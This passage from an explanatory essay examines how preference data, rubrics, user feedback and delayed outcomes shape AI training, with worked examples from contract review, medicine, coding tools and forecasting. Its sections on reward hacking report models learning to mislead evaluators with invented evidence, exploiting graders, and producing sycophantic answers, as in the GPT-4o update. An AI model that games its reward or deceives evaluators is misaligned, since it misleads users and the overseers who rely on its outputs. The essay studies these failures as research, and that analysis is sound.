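
of a true point. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score would rise more slowly than the copy's score, but it would never fall. Because it did fall, the copy's errors must have been of a more troublesome kind.

Training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve that describes overoptimization with reward models also fits these direct methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

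### What more comparisons buy

Training a reward model on more comparisons makes it a better copy of human judgement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Adding more raised the true score and reduced its later decline, though the size of the effect followed no simple formula. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not help.

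Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula. With *M* comparisons, and a language model that may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point, the best achievable gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K}).

If *K* is smaller than log *M*, the developer has more comparisons than it is using and can train further. If log *M* is smaller, the comparisons provide no more reliable signal, and further training may start to do harm.

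The formula describes selecting the best from many answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Comparisons help to find the best answer, but each hundredfold increase in the number of answers adds less than the one before. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), doubling it would require raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

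Aouad and colleagues tested this on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. The formula accounted for about 95 to 99% of the variation in the best score, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. The exact shape is uncertain, because log *M* fitted almost as well in several of the tests. But formulas that grow as fast as √*M* fitted much worse, so the evidence for slow growth looks strong.

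Both experiments make the problem easier than it is in practice, because the judge that supplies the labels also defines the truth. Its labels can be noisy, but they can't be consistently wrong, so as more comparisons bring the copy closer to the judge, they also bring it closer to the truth. When lawyers supply the labels, the copy also learns any mistakes they share, and buying more comparisons doesn't prevent this.

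In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues took about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict the better answer, then gave them three kinds of test that used standards other than these votes.

| Test | What makes an answer better | Effect of more votes |
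|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | It lacks a flaw found in the other answer, such as a false fact | Models of every size improved |
| Objective | It is correct according to a key or a program | The 72-billion model improved on all six tests, the 1.5-billion model on none |
| Subjective | People or GPT-4 preferred it | No model kept improving |

The objective results support the optimists. No one told the models which answers were correct, yet the largest one learned from millions of votes to recognise correct answers elsewhere. Together, the votes worked somewhat like a check on correctness. Stack Exchange may be an unusually good source, though, because voters who try a suggested piece of code soon find out whether it runs.

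Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests reflect different tastes from the voters'. Early in training, their models relied on length, picking the voters' favourite 82% of the time when it was the longer answer but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, the models learned to recognise good short answers too, while some of the subjective tests still favoured long ones. But correcting for length and formatting didn't restore the benefit of more data, and the team leaves the reason open.

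Aouad and colleagues' slow but steady gains are compatible with this. They used the same judge for their labels and their test, whereas Wang and colleagues used different people for each. Votes from one crowd may be a poor guide to how another crowd would choose between two acceptable answers.

The votes were still useful as preparation. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model on a further 7,000 carefully made comparisons, with and without training on the votes first. Starting with the votes raised its accuracy at picking the correct answer to mathematics problems from 69.9% to 77.2%, but its accuracy at predicting which answer ordinary users preferred rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%. A developer of legal AI could likewise start with cheap votes from the public and save its lawyers' time for a few thousand comparisons. The resulting reward model would be good at spotting factual errors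 but would still often mispredict which review people want.

### From a rubric to a score

A verdict tells the developer which review a lawyer prefers but not why. In a rubric, the expert spells out the reasons as criteria, each with a weight. A model grader marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the score used in training is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

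Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that grading a mathematics problem against an answer key is a special case of grading with a rubric, in which the rubric has only one criterion.

One of their training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the model answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's seven criteria include using the right formula, showing the arithmetic, explaining why the first dose should be partial, and recommending about 150.

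In the version of the method that adds up weights, the seven weights total 5.3, of which 1.0 is for the recommended dose. An answer that recommended 400 milliequivalents but got everything else right would score 4.3/5.3, or 81%, though a doctor would probably score it much lower.

Contract review has the same weakness and a worse one. Suppose a client is about to sign a supply contract, and lawyers have written the rubric below. The lawyers missed a schedule at the back of the contract that also makes the client pay any fine a regulator imposes on the supplier. Review A doesn't mention the schedule either, but Review B does.

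| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the supplier's liability cap is too low | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the supplier can leave at a month's notice | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the contract renews automatically | 3 | Yes | No |
| Proposes new wording for each problem it finds | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives clause numbers | 2 | Yes | No |
| Explains the risks in plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
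| **Score** | **20** | **100%** | **75%** |

Review A gets a perfect score, but a client who relied on it would accept unlimited liability. Training would reinforce A's approach over B's, and the model would learn that reading the schedules does not raise its score.

If someone later spots the omission and adds a criterion for it with the top weight of 5, both reviews score 20 out of 25. The clause that could ruin the client then counts for as much as automatic renewal and clause numbers together. To put B clearly ahead, the lawyers would have to decide how much worse unlimited liability is than the other problems, which is much of what clients pay a lawyer to judge.

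The developer could instead add a general criterion, such as "misses no other serious danger", but the grader would itself have to review the whole contract to apply it.

More careful rubrics would help. Three specialists who each spent an afternoon on this contract would probably have found the schedule, and their criteria could then be used to score any number of attempts. More expert time therefore improves the check, but only for dangers the experts can recognise.

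### How well rubric training works

The results are encouraging, though most come from tests that resemble the training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 marking criteria written by doctors. For one set of comparisons, they trained on 3,500 of the conversations and kept 1,000 for testing.

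| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader compares the answer with an expert's | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model that hasn't seen an expert's answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model that has seen an expert's answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics worked much better than imitation. A model that had seen an expert's answer also wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors' own, so developers may be able to turn existing expert answers into graders cheaply. In these comparisons, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, and it allows the grader to treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but it makes it harder to see why an answer received its mark.

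But the same model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers during training and in the test. Doctors wrote the test's criteria but did not mark the answers. If the grader has a weakness, such as giving credit for a vague mention of the right treatment, the trained model could learn to exploit it and score higher on the test without giving better answers. The study's results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, are more independent. Training on science rubrics raised GPQA scores by up to 7% compared with training on marks given without a rubric. The corresponding gain on HealthBench was up to 31%. The two tests cover different subjects and skills, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the HealthBench gain is real, but the GPQA gain is safer evidence of improvement.

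Some of the criteria named mistakes to avoid, and removing all of them left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model writing the rubrics wasn't good at predicting which mistakes matter, since that often takes human experience in the field. Identifying those mistakes may be the best use of experts' time, including in the contract example.

Results from 2026 are similar and raise the same question about who graded the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues used a reward model to achieve large gains on open-ended requests, but those gains were judged by another language model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a grading model's scores improved performance at following instructions,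 which a program can check. There is therefore good evidence that training with learned graders can improve real skills where an independent check exists, but for professional advice, such as a lawyer's or doctor's, the evidence is mostly language models' ratings of other models' answers.

### When the evaluator is fooled

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Programs or models grade most of these tasks, but people can also approve work that only looks right.

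In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this with human evaluators. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and the team compared their verdicts with the truth.

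| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of such answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more of the work after training, but hardly any more of it was correct. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

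These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the story task never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of the story that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the part it saw. Because that model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check answers against the story, training could teach it little except how to sound plausible.

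When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only that one setting and didn't rerun the study with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Wen told them the omission of the full story was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

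The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is somewhat stronger, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too. The reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this because their student evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. Training on this reward produced programs that passed simple tests, and evaluators who used similar tests approved them.

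A legal grader could easily have the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found. Paying a lawyer to read an entire contract costs far more than paying one to read a two-page review of it, so a developer might save money by asking lawyers to compare reviews after only skimming the contract. Those lawyers would be judging mostly how convincing the reviews sound. The money is better spent on having each lawyer read the whole contract, which would give fewer comparisons but much better ones.

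*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different setting. Training on human feedback greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading half-truths.

### Why thumbs misled and accepted code helped

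Companies with popular products can collect judgements from users' reactions without paying for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

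Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have some use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. But people also like answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work on preference data from Anthropic, in which evaluators were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Users also react before they can know whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's first statement, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

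The update passed its pre-release tests because none of them checked for sycophancy either, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A few people with a clear idea of how the model should behave had noticed a problem that a much larger amount of user data had not shown.

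User reactions have worked better for Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of the model throughout the day and trains on people's reactions to them. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

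The training teaches the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. According to a summary on the site Plushcap, the aim is to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. A simple reward would produce this rule. If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing, then a suggestion with a probability *p* of acceptance earns on average

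0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to reject. If they had been accepting 25 out of every 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79. This helps anyone who finds wrong suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

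A programmer's acceptance of a code suggestion is a better signal than a thumbs-up for several reasons. A programmer halfway through a line usually knows what should come next and can recognise it, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave their job doesn't know the answer. The programmer also has to work with the accepted code, which may fail to run a minute later, while a thumbs-up commits the user to nothing. Programmers react to every suggestion they see, but only users who feel like it press a thumb, so the thumbs come from a skewed sample. Finally, a model has little opportunity to please a programmer with a few words of code unless they are what the programmer wanted, but it has many other ways to please someone in a conversation.

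Still, Cursor's published gain is in acceptance, which is what it trained the model to increase. OpenAI's user tests had also looked good on the measures it was watching. In Cursor's favour, acceptance arguably closely tracks what a programmer wants from such a tool, but a tired programmer can accept code with a security hole as easily as code without one.

Tracking what users do after they accept a suggestion can improve the signal. Code that a programmer accepts and soon deletes counts as a success in the acceptance rate, but not in a count of the characters accepted and kept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports both measures for a new model in Copilot, its coding assistant. Accepted and retained characters rose by 20%, and the acceptance rate by 12%.

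In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, its model for longer programming jobs, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. The longer the job, the harder it is for users to tell at first whether the work is sound, so their acceptance will probably be a weaker guide there than for a single line of code.

Legal software could collect both kinds of signal. If it suggests wording to a lawyer who is drafting a clause, acceptance means much the same as it does in Cursor, and wording that stays in the signed contract is a slightly stronger signal. If it reviews a contract for a client who can't judge the result, a thumbs-up mostly shows that the client felt reassured. Even the lawyer's reaction doesn't show what matters most, which is whether the clause will cost the client a fortune in three years, because a clause that will do so looks the same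 at signing as one that won't.

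## What rare and late outcomes can teach

A developer who distrusts opinions about contract reviews could wait to see which contracts lose clients money. These outcomes can expose mistakes that all lawyers share. But ruinous disputes are rare and take years to develop, and it is hard to tell from a single bad result which part of the work caused it.

### When almost every attempt fails

Even at a 2% success rate, more than a quarter of batches of 64 attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. At 0.1%, the share rises to 94% (0.999^64), and the model needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. Mechanize's estimate of training costs comes to $7.50 an attempt, so one success would cost $7,500, compared with $375 at 2%. This helps explain why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees set a minimum success rate of 2 to 3%.

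A model's success rate on a long task can fall below this minimum even if the model is good at every step. If it gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it will complete about 37% of attempts, so a slight improvement from expert demonstrations can be enough to raise the success rate above the minimum.

Developers can also mix tasks of different difficulty. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix might include tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practice on the easier ones can help the model learn to solve the hardest. Once the model succeeds at a task about 70% of the time, the developer might drop it. A success rate of zero can mean the task is impossible, so it helps to know that a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

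A similar problem arises when the model is very good. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, 94% of batches contain only successes, so those batches again offer nothing to compare. Ordinary practice therefore becomes less informative just as the developer is trying to fix the last failures, which determine whether anyone can leave the system unsupervised. Collecting cases like the ones that went wrong and training on them is a good use of domain data, but somebody has to notice the failures first.

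### Which step earned the score

Even when a model completes a thousand-step task, a single score at the end doesn't show which steps mattered. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem.

A popular training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) hardly tries to solve it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, give the formula. Each attempt's reward *r* becomes an "advantage",

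A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward among the attempts at that task and σ is the standard deviation. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then applies that one number to every token of the attempt. If the successful attempt contained a brilliant decision at step 40 and a careless one at step 700, training reinforces both.

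Over many attempts this tends to sort itself out, because the careless decision also turns up in failures while the brilliant one turns up mostly in successes. How many attempts that takes depends on how much the decision matters. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With that many cases, a real difference between the rates *p₁* and *p₂* has an 80% chance of passing the standard 5% test of significance. If a decision raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, detecting the effect takes about 200 attempts with the decision and 200 without it. Detecting a rise to only 11% takes about 15,000 of each. Reinforcement learning doesn't run a separate test for every decision, but the same noise affects it.

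Douglas likes long tasks because their endings can be easier to judge than their middles, but judging only the ending doesn't show which steps helped. A developer could ask experts to score the steps as well, but that would bring back the opinions that outcomes were supposed to replace. The developer could also restart the task from a saved point and count how often the model goes on to succeed. Running 64 continuations from each of 1,000 steps would take 64,000 partial attempts, although a sensible developer would test only a few promising points. This is possible in software because a computer can restore an earlier state, but a company can't return to the month in which it chose its strategy and try again.

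### Counting rare failures

Showing that a system rarely fails takes a surprisingly large number of trials. If it fails on a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

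Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs along the way. (The same rule explains why proving a self-driving car safe takes an enormous number of miles.)

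For contract review, 30,000 trials wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. If a lawyer needs two hours to check each review, the job takes 60,000 hours and costs about $5.4 million at the average pay of American lawyers. But the lawyers would have to recognise every failure. If they all miss the same kind of failure, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures show only that the lawyers found none. The trial contracts also have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use, and strictly speaking, a new version of the model needs a new set of trials.

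Testing whether a change makes a rare outcome less common also takes many cases. Suppose that 10% of contracts with a certain clause lead to a loss, and a developer wants to know whether new wording cuts this to 8%. The developer would need about 3,200 contracts with each wording, according to the formula for comparing rates. If the rates were 1% and 0.8%, it would take about 35,000 of each. A large insurer might have that many comparable contracts, but few law firms would.

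### Results that arrive years later

More cases don't make an outcome arrive sooner. A developer can try a million variations at once, but it has to see the results before it can build on the best ones in the next round. It can complete about four rounds a year if results take 90 days, but only one every five years if they take that long. Cursor, which updates its code suggestions every two hours or less, could complete more than 4,000 rounds a year.

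Suppose each round halves the error rate, which is a generous assumption. A system that starts with errors in 16% of cases would then need four rounds to get down to 1%. That would take about a year if each outcome takes 90 days to arrive, and 20 years if it takes five years. More cases make the measurement in each round more precise, but after the first few thousand the extra precision may hardly matter.

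The developer could start new cases every week, so that after the first five years some results would arrive every week. But each result would be about advice that a model gave five years earlier. By then the developer would have replaced that model many times, and courts, competitors and interest rates would have changed. A newer model might still learn something general from the results about which plans fail, but they would not directly test its own advice.

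Existing records can supply outcomes that would otherwise take years to observe. A bank, for example, can train a model on decades of past loans without waiting for new borrowers to default. This is probably the best case for domain data when outcomes are late, although the records cover only the decisions people made and the conditions at the time.

### Early indicators

A developer can also look for something measurable in the first few months that predicts the final result. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang describe a way to combine several such indicators. It begins with older records that contain both the early indicators *S* and the final outcome *Y*. From these, a researcher estimates *h*(*S*), the average final outcome among people with a given set of indicators. The researcher then runs a new experiment, measures only the indicators, and estimates the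 long-term effect as

average h(S) with the treatment − average h(S) without it.

In a job-training programme in California, employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The method relies on two strong assumptions, even if the new experiment assigns the treatment at random. First, the indicators must capture the treatment's entire effect on the final outcome, so that once the indicators are known, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. Second, the relationship between the indicators and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

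A notorious example of the assumptions failing comes from heart medicine. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial explains that these patients had a higher risk of sudden death, but that nobody knew whether drugs that suppress the extra beats reduced that risk. The trial first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then gave the patients it worked for either that drug or a placebo.

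More patients died on two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, than on placebo, even though the treatment had succeeded by the early indicator. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

The extra beats predicted death among untreated patients. The drugs removed the beats but raised the risk of death in some other way, so the relationship between beats and deaths no longer held. Watching more indicators wouldn't necessarily have helped, because fainting, heart failure and new nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

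A larger set of old patient records would have given a more precise estimate of the link between extra heartbeats and death, but would not have revealed the harm from treating them with drugs. Records of earlier drugs that suppressed the extra beats could have revealed it if they included the deaths that followed.

Whether the other side signs without objecting is an early but flawed indicator of how well a contract was reviewed. Experienced lawyers may well negotiate deals that draw fewer objections and also lead to fewer disputes. But a model that learned to avoid objections could do so by leaving out the clauses that protect its client. Reinforcement learning would make this more likely, just as it makes models more likely to exploit other flawed scores.

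### Practising on the past

Forecasting offers another way to avoid waiting for outcomes. A language model doesn't know what happened after its training text ends, so a developer can ask it to predict later events whose results are already known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that waiting for events is "too slow as a feedback loop".

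The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model can therefore do no better on average than to give its honest probability, even though luck decides many of the individual results.

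Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They started with 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, along with news headlines from before each forecast. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions, then tested the model on 1,265 newer questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
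| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market, and the small model outperformed the much larger o1. Most of that gain came within the first 10,000 questions, after which a single forecast from the best version scored 0.199. The later improvement to 0.190 came from both adding the generated questions and combining seven forecasts, so it isn't clear how much the extra data contributed. Several of the researchers worked for Lightning Rod Labs, whose system generated those questions.

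The experiment also showed how a training method can keep a model from learning enough from rare, large mistakes. With ordinary GRPO, the model became very overconfident, and 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the division by σ in the formula. Suppose the model makes two forecasts of an event that doesn't happen. If they are 0% and 2%, their Brier scores differ by 0.0004. If they are 10% and 90%, the scores differ by 0.8. In both cases, dividing by σ gives the better forecast an advantage of 1 and the worse one an advantage of −1. Extreme forecasts usually score slightly better than moderate ones and occasionally score much worse, but the division gives the large differences no more weight than the small ones. Without it, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, although the model sometimes produced gibberish until the team added penalties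 for it.

Chandak and colleagues turned news articles into questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A model is unlikely to earn a reward by luck on such questions, as it could on yes-or-no questions. A language model wrote 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and about 52,000 remained after filtering. Training on them made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones on 302 later questions. Another small model kept improving as the team added more of the data, eventually gaining 25 percentage points in accuracy. The trained model's confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right on science and general-knowledge tests, so outcome data from one field can teach a model something useful elsewhere.

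The quality of the questions mattered at least as much as their number. More than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier filters contained their own answers. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Once the team removed the leaked answers, training on the same number of questions improved the model's forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

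Results can also leak through the model's training text. If that text includes later news, the model can recall the result instead of predicting it. *TEMPO* (2026) notes that telling a model to ignore anything after the cutoff date doesn't prevent this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), this is because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge predates the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that even if the question itself never appears in the training text, reports of an event's consequences can reveal the result, and the test then understates the model's error rate.

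This makes practising on the past much less useful for distant outcomes. To practise on five-year strategies that ended in 2026, a model would have to be trained only on information from before the end of 2021, so the developer couldn't start from a current model. The developer could train a new one on older text, but that would be expensive, and the model would then be giving advice without any information about the years since. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that avoids leaks by training on live questions as events resolve, but that means waiting for the results again.

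### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap was far too small to distinguish from zero, though professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

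Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been exceptionally accurate. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

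Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas they normally work in teams and update more often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its more serious objection is that many ForecastBench questions come with a prediction market's current price, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. Some of the AI systems' apparent judgement may therefore come from the people who bet in those markets.

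The Metaculus results are harder to dismiss, and the evidence as a whole suggests that the best AI systems are close to the best people on questions that resolve within months. How much of their performance comes from training on outcomes is less clear. Most of the leading systems use general-purpose language models and add tools for finding news and combining forecasts. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed, saying it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

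Start-ups use past outcomes to refine their forecasting systems. They give an AI a snapshot of old information, check its forecast of an event whose outcome is known, change its instructions and try again. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialised systems. If so, general progress in AI has contributed much more than specialisation, which fits the view that better learners will need less domain data.

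Forecasting is also easier to learn from than most decisions because the questions have definite answers and resolve quickly, and the forecaster usually has no influence on the result. A board choosing a strategy needs answers to conditional questions about what would happen under each option. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

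Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose companies that cut prices usually lose money over the next five years. The price cuts may be a bad idea, or companies may cut prices when they are already in trouble. The institute is studying this difference with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Researchers can't replay a real company's history, so more records of price cuts would help only if they showed what trouble the companies were already in.

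Long-range forecasting remains largely untested. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, and Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers favour short questions because they don't want to wait decades for results. It also notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, possibly because they rely on historical rates, which usually work well but fail when conditions are changing fast. Some experts instead think the forecasters made one big error that affected many related questions.

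### The limits of prediction

Some outcomes may be unpredictable even with excellent records and no leaks. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

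The organisers scored predictions by R², the share of the squared error they remove compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best entries from the 160 teams reached an R² of only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical errors were therefore about 11% and 2.5% smaller, respectively, than those from guessing the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

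The size of the errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which technique it used. Nearly every team predicted certain families badly, which suggests that the records lacked something important about them or that something unexpected happened after the child was nine. The teams had only about 2,100 families to train on, arguably far too few to make sense of 13,000 variables, and a dataset covering a whole country might well allow better predictions. More families would help a model find patterns in the existing variables, but they wouldn't add a missing fact about a particular child or reveal a parent's future illness.

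A system can be useful even when individual outcomes are unpredictable, provided its probabilities are accurate. With thousands of similar contracts, a developer can train and test a model to recognise that a clause costs clients money 10% of the time. One contract isn't enough, because a reviewer who ignores the clause will look right nine times out of ten.

To tell a five-year strategy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, researchers would need nearly 400 comparable companies following each strategy. They would also have to assign the strategies at random and wait five years for the results, by which time both strategies might be out of date.

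## Evidence from self-driving cars

Driving is the largest practical test of whether collecting huge amounts of data can remove rare failures. In the cities where Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every five million miles. A car that had such crashes ten times as often would still complete almost every trip without one.

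### What a driving log can teach

A collision is easy to check because the car's sensors register the impact. It is much harder to check whether a cautious manoeuvre was right. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb, and the pedestrian stays there. Braking may have prevented a death, or it may have been unnecessary. The recording can't settle this, because it doesn't show what the pedestrian would have done if the car had kept going. Similarly, when a sepsis alarm succeeds, the hospital's records don't show what would have happened to the patient without it.

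Crashes alone would give developers very little to learn from, but ordinary driving provides frequent feedback. Driving logs record what every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian did next, so developers can train a model to predict these movements and check each prediction against what happened. As with the text used for pretraining, nobody has to label the data.

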